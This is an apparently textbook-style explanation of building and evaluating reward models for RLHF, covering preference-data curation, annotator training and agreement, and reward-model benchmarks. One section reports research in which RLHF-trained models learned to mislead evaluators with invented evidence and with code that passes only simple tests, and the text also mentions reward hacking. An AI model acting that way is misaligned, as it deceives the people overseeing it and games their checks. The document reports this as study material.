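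NVIDIA's model led one benchmark after training on a few thousand good comparisons, but it did less well in later tests. Liu and colleagues evaluated it on seven benchmarks, where it averaged 71.6%, compared with 85.8% for their own 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million curated pairs. The small set also left NVIDIA's model with a strong preference for style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, which expose this preference, the model was right only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

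Liu and colleagues wanted careful labels on a scale that people could not provide alone. They first built up about a million pairs over eight rounds:

1. A language model describes each public pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice is and what a good answer needs.
2. Annotators check a small sample, using search engines and other tools, and make the final judgment themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labeled, and tests it on the pairs that people have checked.
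4. For each human-checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, a program retrieves eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it gets right, the number falls with its confidence, from four at 60% to one at 90%.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. These labels go into the next round of training.

No humans checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model so far agreed with it, and otherwise had the language models judge the pair. It also filtered the pairs with a separate reward model trained only on the human-checked pairs.

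The team tested whether this work helped, using an early version with 16 million pairs. A reward model trained with 12 million added uncurated pairs did no better than the one trained on the small starting set alone, while adding curated pairs kept raising the average score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture, 1.8% of the total, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

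Human checks accounted for most of the improvement in a smaller test of a single round. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9, and direct human curation raised the score to 2.3 points above the starting model's. The team also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs that the pipeline had discarded, and adding these pairs to the training data raised the average from 85.8% to 88.6%.

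Keeping labels because a reward model agrees with them could preserve that model's mistakes. If the model favors length, this filter will keep pairs in which an annotator wrongly chose the longer answer. The human-checked pairs limit this risk, and the final 8-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. A model of the same size with a Qwen3 backbone reached 70.1% with the same data, so good curation does not remove style preferences equally from every backbone.

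### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Even a large, careful dataset can go out of date, because training changes what the policy writes. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and get worse beyond that. If all the responses in the dataset have between 50 and 150 words, a reward model will learn that longer is better, and adding a million more responses of the same lengths won't correct it. Once the policy starts writing 400-word answers, the reward model gives high scores to text that annotators would mark down.

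*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the responses in the training data. That approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

Bai and colleagues addressed this by collecting comparisons from their newest policies and retraining both the policy and the reward model roughly once a week, for about five weeks. They trained each new reward model on the old and new comparisons together. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they often collected data from several versions at once. The whole process added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

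The new comparisons were harder to predict. Although the final reward model was trained on all the data, its accuracy on held-out pairs was 74% for responses from the starting model, 70% for responses from best-of-n selection and 67% for responses from the updated policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and a dataset without them doesn't train the reward model to distinguish between them.

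To test whether refreshing the data helped, the team trained two policies with the same settings and the same amount of preference data. The reward model for the first policy used about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The reward model for the second used about 15,000 comparisons each from the starting model, best-of-n selection and the updated policies. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. Fresher data is the likely reason, but its data was also more varied, and the team thinks its annotators probably improved during the project.

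Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons contained many bad responses but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Annotators tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the *more* harmful one at each turn, which then continued the conversation, so collecting more data the same way would not have filled the gap. Early policies learned exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The team advised others to let the better response continue the conversation.

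Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones with the latest model before each round of tuning, warning that a reward model's accuracy can otherwise "quickly degrade". It still kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the mixture, because they did no visible harm and Meta hoped they would make the reward model harder to exploit.

A simulation supports keeping old comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collection and training with small models, using a larger reward model in place of annotators. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than training on only the latest ones or on a fixed-size sample from every round. The pooled set was larger, which may explain part of its advantage. For most methods,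 the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The policy's own responses can be more useful for training a reward model than better responses from another model. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a reward model trained on pairs of responses from the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with one trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled both sets. After training with the first reward model, the policy had a win rate of 26.8% on health questions and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. After training with the second, it had a win rate of 22.4% and scored 0.280.

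Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rate, and the researchers suspect that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model to favor superficial features that appeal to this judge. *CroCo* (2026) found a similar disadvantage with pairs from a smaller model. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from them and often nothing, while pairs of its own responses improved results in 10 of 14 settings. That experiment used DPO, so it provides only indirect evidence about reward models.

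### When a pair differs in several ways

Fresh, correctly labeled pairs can still leave the reason for a preference unclear. Suppose the chosen answer is correct and has 120 words, while the rejected one is wrong and has 30. A reward model that adds two points for a correct answer and ignores length will score this pair the same way as one that adds two points for the longer answer and ignores correctness.

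| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Loss if the model scores correctness | Loss if the model scores length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 120 words | Wrong, 30 words | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Correct, 30 words | Wrong, 120 words | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Only the second pair shows which of the two models is wrong, and adding more pairs like the first would not help. A dataset therefore needs pairs in which the better answer is shorter, plainer or less confident. Pairing a strong model with a weak one tends to produce few of these, because the strong model's answers often differ in accuracy, length and layout at once.

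Stiennon and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. They also had annotators improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, so that little besides the improvement could explain a preference. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people, but it did noticeably worse when the improvement made a summary shorter. Someone has to write each edit by hand, so such pairs are more practical for a test set than for a training set.

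## Choosing and instructing the annotators

Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. If most of them overlook a bug, the buggy program will appear in the training pairs as the better answer. Developers therefore need annotators who can judge the responses, instructions that define what counts as better, and a way to estimate how often the labels are right.

### Expertise by task

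A careful reader with a search engine can usually choose the better response to an everyday request, such as rewording an email, but judging responses to other requests takes knowledge that most people lack. NVIDIA set separate requirements for the annotators of each part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, who numbered more than 6,400 in total and came from 77 countries and regions.

| Task | What the annotator must be able to do | NVIDIA's approach |
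|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | Read closely and check simple facts | No specialist requirement |
| Code | Tell whether a program works and whether others could maintain it | Work experience in software engineering |
| Mathematics and science | Follow each step as well as check the final answer | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Medicine and law | Notice a dangerous omission | Skipped requests for advice |
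| Other languages | Notice unnatural phrasing or a reply in the wrong language | Fluency in the language |
| Taste and culture | Know what the intended audience would want | No separate requirement |

NVIDIA told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever reason the user gave. This keeps out bad labels from unqualified people. But a reward model trained on the data will still score such advice, even though the data contains no comparisons of it. A developer who needs reliable scores in these fields has to pay doctors or lawyers to compare the answers.

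General preferences can transfer badly to cultural judgments. Yuan and colleagues tested seven general-purpose reward models on the CultureForest benchmark, and all seven picked worse responses than random choice did. All seven did even worse when choosing from 16 responses instead of eight.

The team labeled its own training data with an automatic grader that was given the relevant cultural norm. The researchers compared the grader with human annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People agreed with the grader (0.732) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.700). A written reference can therefore supply some of the missing expertise, although this check depends on how well the annotators themselves knew the 19 cultures.

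### Screening, instructions and checks

OpenAI's 2020 summary study was partly a response to an earlier project, whose models wrote summaries that annotators rated highly and researchers rated poorly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. Their process had four main parts:

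1. **Training.** New annotators did paid practice comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
2. **Reading before comparing.** Annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post.
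3. **Shared questions.** Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool. The team used these to measure agreement and to show annotators where they differed.
4. **Checks for drift.** Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources. If annotators had begun to prefer one source more often, their standards had probably changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

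The team paid annotators by the hour, so rushing earned them nothing extra. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post and ending with conciseness and style.

InstructGPT covered a much wider range of requests, some of them sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues screened annotators for judgment about harmful text as well as quality. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored with a rough cutoff of 6 out of 7. They then said for which topics and cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to choose annotators who could together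 recognize a broader range of sensitive speech.

The InstructGPT instructions changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, and the reward model learned that priority. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a detailed answer to a harmful request could lose a comparison it would have won in training.

NVIDIA's guidelines are more detailed about conflicts between qualities. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should normally decide a comparison only when everything else is equal, and annotators who see a tie should slightly prefer the shorter response. Annotators should weigh errors by their effect rather than their number. In the guidelines' example, an answer that names the right winner of a football tournament but the wrong date and city is better than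 one that gets only the winner wrong.

Annotators could use a search engine but no AI tools, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. These justifications help show whether people follow the guidelines. Words related to correctness appeared in 49% of all justifications and 62% of those for science. Words related to length or detail appeared in 31%, though praise for a "detailed" answer may refer to its content rather than its length.

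The company that manages the annotators can also affect the labels. One contractor handled the general, science and code tasks, where judgments clustered around "better" for one response or the other. Another handled the multilingual tasks, where they clustered around a tie. NVIDIA suggests that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the training explains the gap, a loss that uses preference strength would treat the contractor's habit as a difference in quality.

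### Agreement and the accuracy ceiling

Even trained annotators disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. The last column of the table gives the highest expected accuracy for a perfect scorer measured against single labels, under assumptions explained below.

| People compared | Agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, summary training data | 72% | 83% |
| Screened annotators, InstructGPT | 72.6% | 84% |
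| Researchers, summaries | 73% | 84% |
| Unscreened annotators, InstructGPT | 77.3% | 87% |

The unscreened InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did. Screening can still be useful, because annotators who agree aren't necessarily accurate. For example, two people who both reward a confident tone will agree even when the confident answer is wrong.

NVIDIA instead reports a weighted Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 at chance level to 1 and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Its values range from 0.857 for the multilingual tasks to 0.897 for code. But NVIDIA calculated them after the same filtering as for HelpSteer2, which keeps only the three most similar judgments for each pair, so they are a poor measure of how often two annotators agree. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always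 choose the same one, and the filter would make their random choices look unanimous.

The ceiling comes from a short calculation. Suppose one response in each pair is truly preferred, every annotator picks it with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. For 73% agreement,

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

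Each annotator therefore matches the underlying preference about 84% of the time, so about 16% of the test labels are wrong. Even a scorer that always picks the preferred response would have a measured accuracy of only about 84%. The best summary scorer that Huang and colleagues trained reached 68.9%, roughly 15 points below this ceiling.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, suppose that 46% of pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the other 54%. They would again agree 73% of the time, on all the obvious pairs and half of the rest, but no scorer could be expected to exceed 73%. If annotators' errors are independent, the ceiling lies somewhere between 73% and 84%.

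Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which helps narrow this range. If the disagreements had all been on pairs where either choice was equally likely, a majority vote would not have helped. If all pairs had been equally hard, and the researchers as accurate as the annotators, it would have raised agreement to about 78%. The actual figure is close to that, so the ceiling for these summaries is probably nearer the upper end of the range.

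Majority votes are also more accurate than single labels. If each annotator is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible. A reasonable compromise is to use single labels for training and several labels per pair for the test set.

The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently is a more serious problem, because annotators share habits. When they make the same mistake, they agree with one another, and the calculation counts the agreement as evidence of accuracy. A reward model that has learned the mistake will then score higher on the test than a perfect one would.

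### Mistakes and differences of opinion

The calculation also counts every disagreement as an error. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets that had kept each annotator's choice. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified requests, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Most disagreements came from causes other than error. For example, if a user asks for a poem about the sea, two annotators may disagree without either making a mistake, because only one of them wants it to rhyme.

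Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous preference from a divided one. The usual label records only which response won, so a 3–2 split gets the same label as a 5–0 win. If 60% of annotators like blunt criticism and 40% like a gentler tone, the reward model learns to favor bluntness for everyone.

A majority vote on questions of value mainly reflects whom the developer hired. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. They also had to infer the wishes of customers they had never met. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective preferences and values without bias. Stiennon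 and colleagues recommend including members of the groups a model will affect when people might disagree about how it should behave. Developers should also keep the individual labels, because they cannot recover minority views from the majority vote alone.

Discussion can help separate disagreements caused by misreading from those caused by different values, since people tend to correct a misreading once someone points it out but keep their values. When OpenAI's researchers discussed their summary comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. However, people may also give in to a persuasive colleague, so agreement within the group is weak evidence that the labels have improved.

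Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, avoided this problem by checking each annotator's labels against those of people who had not taken part in the same discussion. They recruited 10 AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model, a task with no answer key. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. They then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

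Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion by itself did not help, as agreement afterward was 49%. When researchers reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Those confident revised judgments made up 18% of the comparisons, so a developer who copied this procedure would get better labels but discard most of them.

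The team also used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement from transcripts of the discussions:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
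| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Better reading, clearer writing and more background knowledge might have prevented about a third of these disagreements. Another 44% came from differing views about the research itself. Careful annotation could not have settled these, though experiments might later show that some of the views are wrong. Baig and colleagues recommend assigning researchers proposals within their narrower areas of expertise.

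### When annotators miss the error

Confident writing can hide mistakes from people who lack the knowledge or time to check it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) asked crowd workers to mark ten types of error in model responses, and a separate group to rate overall quality. The second group gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers then had models write more and less assertive answers, and compared the crowd workers' marks with their own careful annotations. Crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers.

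Training on such judgments can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers from before and after ordinary RLHF on two tasks, programming and answering questions about long passages. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for programming. The trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed others.

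As with other reward hacking, a model can learn to mislead annotators without planning to, because they may rate an error they miss as highly as a correct answer. Developers can reduce the risk by giving annotators more time and better tools, such as the source passage, a search engine or a thorough set of tests. They can also include some pairs with a known correct answer, because agreement rates alone will not reveal an error that every annotator misses.

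Experts also run short of time. The *TASTE* researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes each, and another 60 minutes to discuss them. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The very low agreement between researchers working alone supports that objection.

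### People, models and mixtures

The main reason to label with a language model instead of people is cost. According to Lambert's textbook, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a language model's costs less than a cent. Accuracy depends on the task.

| Annotator | Cost | Evidence on accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generalist | About $1 or more | 72% to 77% agreement on summaries and general requests | Can miss errors in confident answers |
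| Specialist | Usually higher | 53% agreement on research proposals alone, 68% with discussion and a confidence filter | Scarce, and may have to judge work outside a narrow specialty |
| Language model | Under $0.01 | Close to people on cultural advice when given the norm, at most 60% on research proposals | Can repeat one bias across the whole dataset |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the three kinds of annotator. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also reports that GPT-4, the labeler behind several public datasets, scored 86.0% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own responses. Today's models are far stronger, but a reward model trained on one model's labels still learns that model's preferences. NVIDIA's ban on AI tools helps prevent this, since if annotators copied a chatbot's verdicts, NVIDIA would be paying human rates for model labels.

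*TASTE* tests whether models can replace specialists on very subjective work. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. A stricter measure, using only the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

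Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt. Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the other 74 pairs. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

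A low score on *TASTE* shows that a model disagrees with experts, but its judgment isn't necessarily worse. When developers can test a judgment, for example by running the proposed experiment, they should prefer the result to anyone's opinion.

For most preference data, a mixture of human and model labels is the practical choice. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given mixture, and used it to decide which of 10,000 pairs should get a human label. Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so the hardest prompts are not always the best ones to give to human annotators.

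Routing only the hard pairs to specialists can improve on the model's accuracy for much less than the cost of having specialists label everything. Suppose a model labels 80% of pairs with 95% accuracy and the other 20%, the hard pairs, with 60% accuracy, while specialists would get 85% of the hard pairs right. If the model labels everything, 88% of the labels are correct. Sending the hard pairs to specialists raises this to 93%. At $10 per human label and one cent per model label, labeling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $201,000, compared with $1 million for specialists alone.

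The saving depends on knowing which pairs are hard. Disagreement between several models, or a small difference between the scores of the two responses, is a useful sign that a pair is hard, but it misses pairs on which the models are all confidently wrong. Developers should therefore send people a random sample of the seemingly easy pairs too. If the human labels in that sample often differ from the models' labels, more of the seemingly easy pairs need human review.

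## Testing accuracy before use

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers first test the reward model on preference pairs left out of its training data. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response labeled as better gets the higher score. Random scores would give an accuracy of about 50%.

A small test set gives only a rough figure. For an accuracy of $a$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

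$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a reward model scores 70% on 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so its true accuracy is plausibly between 64% and 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, or 800. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. The model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together, so 200 pairs from 50 prompts give a less precise result than 200 pairs from 200 prompts.

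To compare two reward models, a developer should run both on the same pairs and count the pairs that only one model gets right. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, only model A is right on 18 and only model B is right on 12. A's accuracy is 3 percentage points higher, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about $1.96 \times \sqrt{30}/200$, or 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

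As explained earlier, annotator disagreement limits accuracy on such pairs, and annotators' shared mistakes can inflate it. Public tests provide a check from outside.

### What the public tests measure

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, the first widely used public test of reward models. Disagreement between annotators had limited accuracy on older test sets to between 60% and 70%, so the team looked for pairs in which one answer was better for a reason that could be checked, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The test has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

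Some of the ordinary chat pairs compare a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, for example GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. A reward model can get these pairs right by favoring the stronger model's style. ArmoRM, the leader in 2024, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat but only 76.8% on difficult chat.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removes the difference between strong and weak writers by using GPT-4o to write both responses in most of the test. The rejected response contains an error that may be very small. For example, one correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer also had an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, its score rose to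 4.66.

Every response in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing the three versions of the better response with the three versions of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three pair responses in the same style, three are easy because the better response has the more elaborate style, and three are hard because the worse response does. Same-style pairs can still differ in length. In the chat part, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351. A leading reward model from 2024 got 46.6% of the hard pairs right, but by 2025 the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model got 86.5%.

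*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which adds ordinary users' judgments. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. A second part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from the same model. A program has checked these responses for correctness.

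The second part lets researchers test how accuracy changes with the number of responses, which single pairs do not. The reward model picks the best of 1, 2, 3 and eventually 32 responses, and the researchers plot how often its pick is correct. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On programming problems, many reward models' picks got worse as the number of responses grew.

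*RewardBench 2* (2025) makes the task harder by requiring the reward model to pick the one correct response from four. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users, so they do not overlap with common tests of policies. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The format accounts for part of the drop, because a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct response above all three incorrect ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

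One subset, called Ties, also tests the size of score gaps. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to "Name a color of the rainbow": 5.0 for "red", 3.0 for "green" and 2.5 for "brown". Both correct answers beat the wrong one, but the policy would gain four times as much reward by replacing "green" with "red" as by replacing "brown" with "green". The reward model therefore gets credit when the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap among correct ones.

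| Test | Size | Random choice | High scores by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 50% | 89.0% in 2024, 95.15% in 2025 |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% | 70.1% in 2024, 88.2% in 2026 |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | 50% | 66.6% in 2024 for a reward model, 68.6% for a group of prompted judges |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 25% on most subsets | 84.1% in 2026 |

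The 84.1% is the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard according to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). Its lead over second place is 2 points, about the same as the margin of error on its score. The margin of error is that large because the overall score weights all six subsets equally, although the precise-instructions subset has only 160 prompts. The model's 66.3% on that subset has a margin of error of about 7 points.

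Results reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others for developing its method. This leaves 60 test prompts in the precise-instructions subset, and the paper's averages are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-n selection quite well. RewardBench 2 had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

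Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, which is what accuracy measures. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. The selected responses also stay close to what the policy already writes, with a KL divergence from the policy of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 candidates.

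Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The same team trained Tülu 3 with PPO, using 17 different reward models. Those with low scores on RewardBench 2 produced weaker policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones. In earlier PPO experiments that the team cites, reward models of different accuracy also produced similarly good policies, though the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest.

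The mismatches in starting model or training prompts mentioned earlier were an exception to these similar results. They weakened the policy even with some of the highest-scoring reward models, and a smaller KL penalty did not close the gap. This happened even with closely related models, such as reward models that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base model and tokenizer as Tülu 3 but different later training. The team therefore advises developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

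Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question in a simulation where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved with each substitute:

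$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the substitute, and $\pi^{*}$ is the policy trained with the true score. If training with the true score raises $J$ from 1 to 3, and training with the substitute raises it from 1 to 2.2, the result is 0.6.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies. Scores for separate subjects were even less dependable. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. The team ran PPO without a KL penalty, which may have made the results harder to predict than in ordinary training.

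In the PPE study, Frick and colleagues had each of nine reward models choose among 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the trained policies. Five policies were rated higher than the original model, and the other four were rated slightly lower, within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

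Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, so the highest correlation is probably inflated. Both the test votes and the final ratings came from Chatbot Arena, which also favors this measure. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ratings better than its average score did, possibly because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is unreliable.

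RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, so small differences at the top of that leaderboard were useless for choosing among the nine reward models. This doesn't show that a low scorer would have done better, because all nine had been chosen from RewardBench's high scorers.

The PPE experiment also shows that a reward model can improve a policy built on a different starting model, despite the warning about mismatched starting points. A reward model built on InternLM2, which comes from a different developer than Llama, raised the Llama policy's rating from 1178 to 1204. DPO may be less sensitive to a mismatch than PPO because it learns from a fixed set of the starting model's own responses.

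### What a ranking leaves out

Accuracy measures how often the better response scores higher, but not by how much. In the boiling-point example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.6 points multiplied the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 400. A gap of 0.06 would multiply them by only 1.8, although the ranking would be the same.

If the gaps between a reward model's scores are all ten times too small, multiplying the scores by ten fixes them. Uneven gaps are harder to correct. A reward model might score a good answer 5 points above gibberish but separate two typical answers from the policy by only 0.05. The policy doesn't write gibberish, so the large gap doesn't affect its training. A reward model can also rank nine pairs of answers correctly by 0.1 points each and the tenth pair incorrectly by 3 points. Its accuracy is 90%, but the policy can gain far more reward from the one mistake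 than from the nine correct rankings.

Razin and colleagues analyzed the effect of small gaps using reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt differ. They proved a lower limit on the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount, and this limit is proportional to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times higher, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

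They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, adjusted to the same overall scale. ArmoRM supplied the true preferences. One reward model had perfect accuracy but artificially small gaps between its scores, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward, but this advantage was temporary because true quality levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

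A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment, a reward model with a RewardBench score of 65.4 gave scores with the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. The best reward model also differed between policies.

Benchmark accuracy is also limited because models other than the policy wrote the test responses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, then tested each reward model on both kinds of response.

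| Training prompts with the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on public responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A test on public responses would have favored the reward model in the bottom row, but that model was the least accurate on the text it had to score during training. The researchers found that reward models with this combination of results worked poorly for training language models and tended to cause reward hacking.

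Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Doing so raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered the correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64. Their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, which probably affects accuracy on all kinds of text. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses, so their reward models were more likely to do well on one kind of text and badly on another. Developers often compare reward models trained on different data, so they should test on both the policy's own responses and responses from other sources.

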